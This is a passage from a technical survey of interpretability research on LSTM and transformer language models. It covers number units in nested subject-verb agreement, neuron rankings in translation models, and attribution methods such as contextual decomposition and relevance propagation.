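Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction in the study in which they replicated the number units in 20 Italian networks. They varied whether the two subject-verb pairs were nested or successive, and whether the inner pair was short or long. The table gives results for the Italian LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on sentences whose two subjects differ in number. The translated examples show only the structure. In the successive sentences, "inner verb" means the second verb.

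| Type | Example | Inner verb | Outer verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short successive | *the son says that the boy loves* | Almost no errors | Not tested |
| Long successive | *the son says that the friend next to the boy knows* | Almost no errors | Not tested |
| Short nested | *the son that the boy observes avoids* | Many errors, but better than chance | Better than chance |
| Long nested | *the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids* | Worse than chance | Better than chance |

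The long successive sentences show that the network can carry the second subject's number past another noun once the first subject has its verb. In these sentences, unit 815, the most important number unit, returned to its baseline after *says* and then stored the second subject's number. In nested sentences, it held the outer subject's number throughout the inner clause.

The second most important unit also stored the outer subject in long nested sentences, so having two number units did not let the network store two subjects.

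The network can still handle agreement in short inner pairs because no other noun comes between *boy* and *observes*, so the short-range units still encode the number of *boy*. The long-range units favor the wrong verb form when the two subjects differ in number, which could explain why the network still made many errors.

The researchers had identified the number units by how ablating them affected performance on simpler sentences, so those ablations could not show whether the account applied to other constructions. The nested sentences tested the account on a new construction in an intact network. It predicted that the network would fail on the shorter dependency and succeed on the longer one, whereas an explanation based only on distance would predict the opposite. A rule that always matched the verb to the first noun would explain the results on long nested sentences, but it would get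 every inner verb wrong in short nested sentences with mismatched subjects, and the network did better than chance on those.

But the test does not directly show that the number units cause the errors. Ablating unit 815 while the network processes long nested sentences would be a stronger test. If the unit's stored value causes the errors on the inner verb, removing it should improve accuracy on that verb and reduce accuracy on the outer one. The improvement should be clearest in sentences like *the son that the girls next to the fathers*, where the short-range units favor the correct verb. Lakretz and colleagues ablated units only in sentences with a single subject-verb pair.

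The English LSTM fits the account less well. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* On long nested sentences, it scored below chance on the inner verb in exactly the cases in the last row of the first table, where both other nouns differ in number from the inner subject. It scored above chance on the outer verb. On short nested sentences, however, it made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, with error rates above 20%. Units 776 and 988 should have prevented errors on the outer verb, so other parts of the network must also affect the result.

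### Italian speakers on the same sentences

Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people make similar errors. They tested 61 psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native Italian speakers. Each student read 540 sentences over two sessions, one word every half second. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, as in *the brother that the student welcome loves the farmers*. Another third were fillers, many with other kinds of mistakes. The students pressed a key if they noticed a violation, judged the sentence at the end, and then learned whether they were right. The researchers counted each missed wrong verb as an agreement error.

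The students made few errors on successive sentences. On nested sentences, they missed more violations when the two subjects differed in number, and this effect was larger for the inner verb than for the outer one (p = 0.02 for short inner pairs and p = 0.008 for long ones). The network had shown the same pattern.

The main difference between the network and people was on the inner verb of long nested sentences, where the network fell below chance but people stayed slightly above it (p = 0.028). Lakretz and colleagues had also predicted that a mismatch in number between the two grammatical subjects would cause more inner-verb errors when the inner pair was long than when it was short. The network showed this pattern, but the difference was not significant in people.

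The comparison with chance is hard to interpret because the network and the students did different tasks. The network had to prefer one of two verb forms before seeing the verb, while the students had to notice a mistake after reading the verb. A student who called every sentence incorrect would have missed no violations, so a general tendency to report mistakes could have kept the human error rate below 50%.

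Other theories, such as the dependency locality theory reviewed by Lakretz, Dehaene and King, also predict that inner verbs are difficult. This theory estimates the difficulty of connecting a verb to an earlier noun by counting the new nouns and verbs introduced since that noun, including the verb itself. In *the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids*, connecting *loves* to its subject, *girl*, scores 2 (*fathers* and *loves*), and connecting it to its object, *son*, scores 3. The total for *loves* is 5, while connecting *avoids* to *son* scores 4. The theory concerns processing effort rather than agreement errors, but it predicts that the inner verb is harder without assuming any number units. The similarity between people and the LSTM is therefore weak evidence that they use the same mechanism.

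### Nested agreement in transformers

The 2022 study mainly tested transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, while RoBERTa fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. On short nested sentences such as *the keys that the man holds are*, the largest GPT-2 was close to perfect on both verbs. The researchers then added three words, as in *the keys that the man near the cabinet holds are*. Every GPT-2 model fell below chance on the inner verb when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The RoBERTa models also fell below chance in the reverse case.

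This makes the LSTM's failure weaker evidence for the number-unit account. A transformer can access *man* directly when it predicts *holds*, so it does not need to keep the number in a recurrent unit. If models without such units fail on the same verb, the failure alone is not enough to identify the mechanism. Ablations and the activity of unit 815 still separately support the LSTM account, but the GPT-2 models may have failed for a different reason.

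The test conditions also mattered. Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that people received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no examples. The Italian students practiced on 40 sentences at the start of each session. Lampinen therefore gave the transformer Chinchilla a few example sentences before each test. Lappin (2026) writes in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that two examples were enough for the 7-billion-parameter version to match or exceed human performance, and that the 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples improved both further.

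Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so Chinchilla must already have been able to handle these sentences. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the hardest structures. The apparent human advantage over transformers may therefore have come largely from practice.

More recent studies of nested sentences often use comprehension questions instead of testing verb forms. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), people correctly answered 32.3% of questions about sentences with two levels of nesting, while GPT-5 and o3 both scored 98%. Smaller models' scores ranged from 88% for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters to 25% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion.

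A model may score well on such questions without always following the grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models on 360 sentences at six levels of complexity. Each plausible sentence had an implausible partner with the same structure. Accuracy fell as complexity increased, and the gap between plausible and implausible sentences widened, which suggests that the models relied more on meaning when the structure was harder.

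*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) measured the surprisal (negative log probability) that various transformers, including Bloom and Gemma 3, assigned to correct and incorrect verbs inside relative clauses. Most of the models showed the best-known human effect of a misleading noun, but they also showed effects that people do not. The results differed greatly between models, so transformers do not share a single pattern of errors that could be compared with the LSTM's.

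### A memory limit or rare training sentences

In some LSTMs, a number unit can hold more than one number at a time, although the original prediction assumed it could not. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on an artificial language in which they could control how deeply subject-verb pairs were nested. In an LSTM trained on the most deeply nested text, unit 23 carried the numbers of three subjects at once. In sentences with three nested pairs, ablating this unit reduced accuracy on the middle and outer verbs to around chance or below when the verb's subject was singular.

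The unit stored the different numbers at different scales. A simple rule shows how this can work. Let plural be $s = 1$ and singular be $s = -1$, and update the stored value $c$ as follows:

$$\text{at a noun:}\; c \to \tfrac{1}{3}c + s \qquad\qquad \text{after its verb:}\; c \to 3(c - s)$$

From $c = 0$, a plural outer subject sets $c$ to 1, and a singular inner subject then lowers it to $-0.67$. The negative sign correctly predicts a singular inner verb. After that verb, the second rule returns $c$ to 1, which predicts a plural outer verb. The rule works without a separate record of $s$ because the sign of $c$ always matches the number of the latest subject whose verb has not yet appeared.

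In this example, each new subject shrinks the trace of earlier ones to a third of its size, so small errors can eventually erase it. Unit 23 had a similar weakness. It kept the subjects' numbers distinct with two filler words between successive nouns and verbs, but with twelve filler words it did not reliably preserve the outer subject's number, even with only two nested pairs.

Another possible explanation for the Italian network's failure is that long nested sentences are rare in its training text. Errors on them add very little to the average prediction loss, so training only weakly favors developing a memory for two subjects. Results from the artificial language give this explanation some support, because an LSTM trained on text with frequent nesting did develop such a memory.

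Lakretz and colleagues offer two replies to the rarity explanation. First, they trained six kinds of recurrent network on artificial sentences with up to five nested pairs, and all six still failed on deeper ones. Two of the six had an added stack, a memory designed for nested structures. This is good evidence that the networks had not learned a general rule for nesting. But rarity may still matter, because networks trained on deeper nesting did better on deeply nested sentences.

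Their second reply is that the Italian network was trained on about 80 million words, while children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years, and that people rarely encounter long nested sentences either. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but it does not establish why the network failed, because people may learn more than the network does from a few examples.

The rarity of long nested sentences in the training text may explain why the Italian network learned to store only one subject's number, and the number units may explain why it then chose the wrong inner verb so often. Retraining the network on many more of these sentences would help show whether the errors come from too few examples or from a limit of the architecture. If the network learned to handle the inner verb, researchers could check whether it had developed more number units or had learned to store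 two numbers in one unit.

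## Ranking neurons in LSTM translation models

The search for number units started from one grammatical property and a set of test sentences, so it could find only units for that property. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important units without choosing a property in advance. They reasoned that networks trained separately on similar tasks should learn similar things, so a unit with a close counterpart in another network is probably important.

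Bau and colleagues tested this idea on LSTMs that translate. An encoder reads the source sentence and produces a hidden state for each word, and a decoder writes the translation one word at a time. A mechanism called attention lets the decoder draw on all the encoder's states at every step. They trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models per language, and the other three reproduced the English input. The three models in each group learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences. Each model had two layers of 500 units, and the analysis covers the encoder's top layer.

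### Four rankings

Let $x_i^m$ be the activations of unit $i$ in model $m$ over all the words of a text, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two units' activations. The maximum correlation of a unit is its best match anywhere in the other models:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\,m' \neq m} |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

Minimum correlation finds the best match in each of the other models and keeps the weakest of these:

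$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m} \max_j |\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})|$$

Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, with two units each. The table gives invented correlations for the units of model A.

| Unit | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Maximum correlation ranks A1 first because A1 correlates strongly with B1, while minimum correlation ranks A2 first because A1 has no good match in model C. The correlation of −0.7 counts as 0.7 because the sign of an LSTM unit's activation is arbitrary.

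Both scores compare single units, so they can miss information that another model spreads across many units. If a unit in one model equals the scaled sum of 50 equally variable, uncorrelated units in another, its correlation with each of them is only 0.14. The regression ranking avoids this problem by predicting each unit from all the units of another model. Units with smaller prediction errors rank higher, and the error in this example would be zero.

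The last method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), ranks directions instead of units. It first reduces each model's activations to the principal components that explain 99% of their variance. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each model, whose values correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on.

### Erasing units and measuring the translation

To check whether highly ranked units matter, Bau and colleagues set some of them to zero and measured translation quality with BLEU, an automatic score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed as a quick and cheap substitute for human judges. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the usual formula:

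$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also appear in a human translation, and $BP$ lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Suppose the human translation is *the committee supported the efforts of the authorities* and the model outputs *supports* instead of *supported*. The four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5. Their product is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.59, or 59 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100. One wrong verb form lowers this short sentence's score by 41 points, but the score is normally calculated from counts pooled over a whole test set, where a single error matters far less.

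In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 50 of 500 units (10%) lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. The results were similar for all three rankings of units, and the same pattern held for other language pairs. Erasing the top five SVCCA directions (1%) lowered BLEU by about 15 points. Each direction can involve all 500 units, so this result does not mean that the model depends on only five units.

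The researchers erased the units after the encoder had processed the input, so the experiment tests whether the decoder depends on them, but not whether the encoder uses them to process later words. Ablating the number units did show whether a language model uses those units to process later words.

Zeroing a unit with large values changes more, so the top units might also matter simply because they are more active. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a German–English model by ranking units by variance and by distance from the mean, neither of which requires a second model. Erasing the top units in these rankings did less damage than erasing the top units by maximum correlation, and their top 50 units overlapped with the maximum-correlation top 50 by less than 10%. Agreement between models therefore identifies something that these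 simple measures of activity miss.

### Position, parentheses and tense

Many top-ranked units tracked simple properties. Bau and colleagues calculated how much of each unit's variance was explained by a word's position in the sentence, and how much by the word itself. The table sorts each method's top ten units in one English–Spanish model by whether either property explained more than half the variance.

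| Ranking | Position | Current word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum correlation | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum correlation | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Regression | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Position alone explained 92% of the variance of unit 464, which came first or second in all three rankings of units. Bau and colleagues suggest that a few units are enough to represent position, and that information about the current word is spread over many. This would explain why the methods that combine units mostly found information about the current word.

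Maximum correlation also found the most units with less obvious roles. One became active for several words after *and* or *or*, and three others followed the boundaries of noun phrases. The best of these three could classify words as beginning, inside or outside a noun phrase with 80% accuracy.

The clearest example of a unit that recurs across models is one that detects parentheses. In 13 of the 15 translation models, one unit identified words inside parentheses, quotes or brackets with an F1 score between 0.54 and 0.76, while the second-best unit scored at most 0.44. These units resemble the bracket cells in character models. Ranking by maximum correlation placed all 13 among the top 37 units in their models. In the other two models, no unit stood out, and the best candidates ranked 119th and 140th. The scores are moderate, however. An F1 score of 0.6 could mean that four in ten of the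 words the unit picks out are not inside parentheses.

A unit in an English–Arabic model tracked tense, with an F1 score of 0.56. It was positive for present-tense verbs such as *recalls* and negative for past-tense verbs such as *published*. It also classified *held* as past tense, although the word has no past-tense ending, but it responded weakly to plural nouns such as *videos*, probably because they end in *s* like present-tense verbs. Its correlations with its closest counterparts in the French models were −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48, so those units tracked the same property with the opposite sign.

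In the three models that only reproduced English, the best correlations were much weaker, at −0.33, −0.19 and −0.03. Such a model can copy a verb without distinguishing past from present, whereas a translation model usually has to choose a verb form. All the models took the same kind of English text as input, so this comparison is good evidence that the tense unit develops because of the task.

### Changing tense, number and gender

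Bau and colleagues then tried to control the translation by changing a few units at a single source word. If $\mu_1$ is a unit's average value for the original property and $\mu_2$ its average for the desired one, they set the unit to

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

With $\beta = -1$, the unit takes its average value for the desired property, and more negative values of $\beta$ push it further. For example, if a tense unit averages −0.4 for past verbs and 0.3 for present ones, then to change past to present, $\beta = -1$ sets the unit to 0.3 and $\beta = -2$ sets it to 1.0. The researchers counted a change as successful if the corresponding word in the translation had the desired property.

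| Change | Units modified | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The tense unit had more influence than these rates suggest. When the researchers tried to change past to present, the verb stayed in the past only 7% of the time. In most failures, the translation had no word with a recognizable tense, which may mean that the decoder rephrased the sentence or that the change damaged it. At the best setting, BLEU fell by about two points.

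Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender were harder to control because the model distributes them over more units. Another, simpler explanation for gender is that most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder has to find a different noun, whereas it can change tense by using another form of the same verb. In one successful example, the translation of *parties* changed from the feminine *partes* to the masculine *partidos*. Many nouns have no synonym of the other gender, and the method could fail on them even if a single unit represented gender.

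The encoder represents Spanish gender to some extent, although it reads only English. One unit was strongly positive for *islands* and *measures*, whose Spanish translations are feminine, and strongly negative for *principles* and *aspects*, whose translations are masculine.

The number experiment also shows that clamping a unit to an extreme value can ruin the translation. A moderate change turned *las partes interesadas* ("the interested parties") into the singular *la parte interesada*, with a matching article and adjective. A larger change produced *gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but makes no sense as a translation.

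### Ranking units with a classifier

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked units by how useful they are for predicting a chosen property, such as part of speech. They trained a linear classifier on the activations with both an L1 and an L2 penalty:

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $l_i$ is the correct label for word $x_i$, and $\theta$ contains the classifier's weights. Adding the L2 penalty keeps groups of correlated units, where L1 alone might keep only one unit from each group. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues selected the units with the largest weights until they accounted for a small share of the total weight, then gradually raised that share. If four units have weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first unit enters the list at 50% and the second at 80%.

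By this measure, a couple of units were enough for the names of months, while nouns, verbs and adjectives each involved several dozen. The exact counts depend on the penalties and on the cutoff of 25% of the total weight. The contrast is still plausible, because there are only twelve months and a classifier needs more information to recognize thousands of nouns.

The researchers then compared LSTM translation models with LSTM language models. They retrained the classifier on only the top or bottom 10% of units and measured its accuracy.

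| Task | Translation, top | Translation, bottom | Language model, top | Language model, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French parts of speech | 88.4% | 72.1% | 83.7% | 61.8% |
| English parts of speech | 89.1% | 80.6% | 85.8% | 62.4% |
| English semantic tags | 85.6% | 73.4% | 78.9% | 67.8% |
| German parts of speech | 91.4% | 77.1% | 87.2% | 41.7% |

The average gap between top- and bottom-ranked neurons was 12.8 percentage points in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models, so the translation models seem to spread information more evenly. But German accounts for much of the difference, and for semantic tags the gap was slightly smaller in the language model. The translation encoder also read each sentence in both directions, while the language model read in only one, so 10% of the language model's neurons was probably half as many as 10% of the encoder's.

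A unit that helps the classifier may contribute little to translation. When Dalvi and colleagues erased units in the classifier's order, BLEU fell less than when they worked from the top of the maximum-correlation ranking, but more than when they worked from the bottom of that ranking.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified another problem with this method. It tests a ranking with the classifier that produced it, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. In some tests on a multilingual transformer, a different type of classifier did better with randomly chosen units than Dalvi and colleagues' type did with its own top units. They also found that setting units to zero was a poor test of what those units do. Pushing 50 units towards the values typical of the other gender changed a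 Spanish word's gender, and nothing else about it, in 37% of cases, while setting the same units to zero never did.

### Units that track output length

A translation model also has to end its output at the right point. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) first studied a small LSTM that copied strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. One unit's value fell by about 1 for each letter the encoder read and rose by about 1 for each letter the decoder wrote. When the value returned to about zero, the network was ready to end the string. LSTMs learn the same kind of counter for $a^nb^n$. In a full-sized translation model, a group of units together tracked the length.

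A model with such units may still prefer outputs of the wrong length. Translation systems often give a high probability to an empty translation, and Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) identify two reasons in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*. One is that all outputs end with the same stop symbol, whatever their length, which raises the relative probability of stopping immediately. The other is label smoothing, a training method that discourages the model from being fully confident in the correct word.

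Some transformers also represent length mostly across groups of units. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, trained small networks to predict how many tokens Llama-2-13B-Chat had written so far. With all the units from one early layer, these networks explained at least 94% of the variance, while the best single unit explained 11% to 42%, depending on the prompt and on fine-tuning. But a few units could affect the output. In one example, multiplying the ten most informative units by −10 lengthened a summary from 7 words to 19, while scaling the ten least informative units had no effect.

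### How far agreement between models can be trusted

Comparing models guards against reading too much into a chance finding in one model, which was a risk with Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's word unit. The parenthesis units appeared in 13 separately trained models, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Recurring units may also be easier to interpret. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, found that units with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer matches in other models, although the relationship was weaker in language models than in vision models.

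A high maximum correlation is less impressive than it looks because it is the highest of thousands. With 18 models of 500 units, each unit is compared with 8,500 units in the other 17 models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) corrected for this by subtracting the unit's highest correlation with random mixtures of the other model's units.

Low scores are probably misleading more often than high ones. A low score can mean that a unit is unimportant, or that other models represent the same information in combinations of units. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared the LSTM-based ELMo with several transformers, including BERT and GPT-2. The models' overall representations were fairly similar, but few individual units had close matches in a different type of model. Differences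 in training data may explain some of this. The similarities were strongest when the researchers predicted one unit from all the units in another model's layer, as in the regression ranking, so a search based only on pairs of units would miss much of what the models had in common.

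## Attributing LSTM predictions to words and to internal paths

Rankings identify the units that matter on average over many sentences, but they don't explain a single prediction, such as why an LSTM preferred *greets* to *greet* after *the boy near the cars*. Attribution methods are meant to explain single predictions, but they are hard to apply to LSTMs. The gates multiply values together, so one word can matter by changing the effect of another.

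### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition. The researcher chooses a phrase, and the method splits both of the LSTM's state vectors at every step:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad\qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

Here $\beta$ is the part that comes only from the phrase, and $\gamma$ is the part that involves anything else. The method carries both parts through the gates to the end of the text, where the output weights turn $\beta$ into the phrase's score.

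The squashing functions are an obstacle, because tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and colleagues therefore average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could arrive. With two inputs, $a$ and $b$, the share of $a$ is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(a) + \big(\tanh(a+b) - \tanh(b)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the effect of $a$ if it is added first, and the second is its effect if it is added after $b$. The two shares always add up to tanh($a+b$). The sigmoid function in the gates works the same way.

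For example, suppose an LSTM has read *not* and now reads *good*, and consider one unit whose cell is empty. Its candidate value receives 1 from *good* and −2 from the hidden state that *not* left behind, so the candidate is tanh(−1), or −0.76. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.48 to *good* and −1.24 to *not*. The input gate receives 1 from *good* and nothing from *not*, and its learned offset is 0. Its value is 0.73, made up of 0.50 from the offset and 0.23 from *good*. The cell stores the product of gate and candidate, which has four parts:

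| Part of the candidate | Times 0.50 (offset) | Times 0.23 (*good*) |
|---|---|---|
| *good*, 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| *not*, −1.24 | −0.62 | −0.29 |

As the chosen phrase, *good* contributes 0.35 (the top row) and *not* contributes −0.62. The remaining −0.29 is the interaction between the two words, so it counts only when the phrase is *not good*, which contributes −0.56 in total. The method therefore scores *good* as positive even though the cell is negative after the network reads it.

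This separation is incomplete. Without *not*, the share of *good* in the candidate would be 0.76 instead of 0.48, so the score attributed to *good* alone still depends on its context.

### Sentiment and negation

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs that classified reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and Yelp. In the negative phrase *used to be my favorite*, it scored *my favorite* as strongly positive and *used to be* as strongly negative. The other methods they tried scored *favorite* as neutral or negative.

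They also collected Treebank reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They compared the scores of positive and negative phrases using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they are fully separate. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and a gradient method reached 0.61. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes from a neutral baseline to its real value, reached 0.33.

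For negation, they subtracted the scores of the negating word and the negated phrase from the score of the whole, as in the example above. The resulting interaction scores clearly separated phrases such as *isn't a bad film* from phrases such as *isn't very interesting*. Deleting words and measuring the change in the output separated them less well.

These results show that the scores are sensible, but they may not describe what the LSTM does. In another test, the correlation between word scores and the weights of a bag-of-words classifier was 0.76 on the Treebank and 0.52 on Yelp. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, object that such a classifier ignores word order, which the LSTM can use. Human labels for phrases have a similar problem, because people assign them without seeing the rest of the sentence.

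### Relevance propagation through gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It starts with the score of one class and divides this "relevance" among the units that produced it, then among the units that produced those, until it reaches the words. If unit $j$ has the value $z_j$, a weighted sum of earlier values $z_i$, then each earlier unit receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

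apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if a unit's value of 2 is the sum of 3 and −1, and its relevance is 4, the two inputs receive 6 and −2.

This rule works only for sums, but a gate multiplies the signal. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, the result is 2, which can't be split into a part from the gate and a part from the signal. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect, because it controls how much of the signal reaches later units and therefore how much relevance comes back.

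The drawback is that a word or unit receives no relevance for opening or closing a gate. Unit 1150, which may control when the number units store a subject, would receive none through its connections to their gates.

The 2019 study compared this rule with several alternatives on a task with a known answer. The researchers trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add two marked numbers in a sequence, and another 50 to subtract the second from the first. A good attribution method should give each number a relevance matching its contribution to the result. On addition, the relevances from the signal-takes-all rule, contextual decomposition, occlusion (setting an input to zero) and gradient times input had correlations above 0.999 with the correct values.

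Subtraction was harder. The middle columns of the table give the correlation between each number and its relevance, which should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. The last column comes from a separate test on film reviews.

| Method | First number | Second number | Word deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, signal takes all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 97 |
| Relevance, equal shares | 0.077 | −0.289 | −3 |
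| Relevance, shares by size | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 92 |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 66 |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 96 |

An LSTM can add without tracking which number came first, but to subtract, it must use its gates to treat the second number differently. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because the gates are close to 0 or 1, where splitting them into shares becomes inaccurate.

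The word-deletion test removes up to three words from correctly classified reviews, starting with those the method ranks as most relevant, and measures how far accuracy falls. Scores are scaled so that 0 is no better than random deletion and 100 is as good as ranking words by how much the predicted probability changes when each is deleted on its own, which is almost the same procedure as the test itself.

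Contextual decomposition did nearly as well as relevance propagation on this test, although it failed at subtraction. It could do so because a method scores well if it ranks the few most important words correctly, and in reviews these are often words such as *horrible* that matter regardless of order. The toy task is a stricter test, but results from a network with one unit may not hold for one with hundreds.

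Relevance propagation also gave reasonable results for negation. In 213 two-word examples such as *not good*, the negating word had an average relevance of 2.5 towards the negative class, and the positive word averaged −1.4. Unlike contextual decomposition, the method gives no separate score for the interaction between the two words.

### Default number and gender

The original contextual decomposition method excludes from a phrase's contribution any product that involves the surrounding words. This is too strict for subject-verb agreement, because the subject determines the verb's form but later words help open the gates that release this information at the right time. Jumelet and colleagues therefore generalized the method so that researchers can choose which products to count. Their main version also counts products in which the phrase supplies the signal and its context supplies the gate.

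They applied it to the English LSTM in which the number units had been found. They reported a singular default, based partly on how well selected parts of the decomposition predicted the verb. The table gives accuracy for the whole network, the subject's contribution, the contribution of the learned offsets in the gates and candidates, and the subject's contribution without those offsets.

| Words before the verb | Whole network | Subject | Offsets | Subject without offsets |
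|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the boy near the car* | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| *the boy near the cars* | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| *the boys near the car* | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| *the boys near the cars* | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The offsets almost always favor a singular verb, whatever the subject, but a plural subject is enough by itself for the model to predict a plural verb. Word frequency does not explain this singular default, since the plural verbs in the test were over five times as common as the singular ones in the training text.

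However, the measured size of the default depends on where the method places the offset in the ordering. Murdoch and colleagues had obtained better results by always placing it first, which gives it more credit. On the simplest singular sentences, accuracy without the offsets is 69.7% if the method uses all orderings and only 7.7% if the offset comes first. Jumelet and colleagues reached the same general conclusion with both versions, but the difference shows that these percentages do not directly measure the network.

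They also studied pronouns in sentences such as *The father likes the woman, because he*, where *she* would be equally grammatical. The LSTM always preferred *he* when both nouns were male, and did so in 1.2% of cases when both were female. When the nouns differed in gender, it preferred *he* in 58.6% of cases if the male noun was the subject and 37.0% if the female noun was. The offsets alone always favored *he*.

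Job titles showed the effect of this default more clearly. Even with two stereotypically female jobs, such as *nurse* and *housekeeper*, the LSTM gave *he* a higher probability than *she* in 84.6% of cases. The default here is also the more common category, since *he* appeared nearly four times as often as *she* in the training text.

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, applied relevance propagation to subject-verb agreement in the same LSTM. The LSTM was more accurate on sentence types where the subject more often had the highest relevance (a correlation of 0.65). But after phrases such as *The surgeon in front of the ministers*, it was 84% accurate even though the subject had the highest relevance in only 32% of cases. The other noun had the highest relevance in 28% of cases, and a word with no grammatical number, such as *the*, had it in the remaining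 40%.

Some of this relevance may be real. Hao found that capitalizing the first word raised accuracy on these sentences from 65% to 84%, probably because a capitalized *The* signals that the next noun is likely to be the subject. Jumelet and colleagues also found that words without grammatical number contributed to singular verbs. Both methods therefore attribute the prediction to more than the subject.

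### Longer dependencies built from shorter ones

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used contextual decomposition to measure how strongly an LSTM combines two words or phrases, $A$ and $B$:

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A \cup B} - (h_A + h_B) \rVert}{\lVert h_{A \cup B} \rVert}$$

Each $h$ is the part of the hidden state that the method assigns to those words. If the words contribute independently, the result is 0. Applying the same formula to the amounts written to the cell in the *not good* example gives 0.29/0.56, or about 0.52.

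In an LSTM trained on Wikipedia text, this interdependence was generally higher for words that are close in the sentence's grammatical structure. The pattern held when Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs the same number of words apart, and it was clearer for pairs with more words between them. The LSTM therefore seems to combine a word mostly with its grammatical neighbors, although nothing in its architecture requires this.

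They then studied how an LSTM learns a dependency such as *either … or*. They generated a million random symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted 1,000 sequences, each made of an opening symbol, a fixed number of filler symbols and a closing symbol. In one version of the data, the fillers appeared only inside these sequences. In the other, the fillers came from 100 phrases that each also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, so the network could learn them separately.

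Familiar fillers helped the LSTM learn sooner to predict the closing symbol, but it failed when tested on new fillers. Contextual decomposition showed that the opening symbol alone still raised the probability of the closing one, so the LSTM had learned some connection between them. But it relied heavily on interactions between the opening symbol and the filler, and their interdependence grew during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs learn short sequences first and then build on them to learn longer dependencies.

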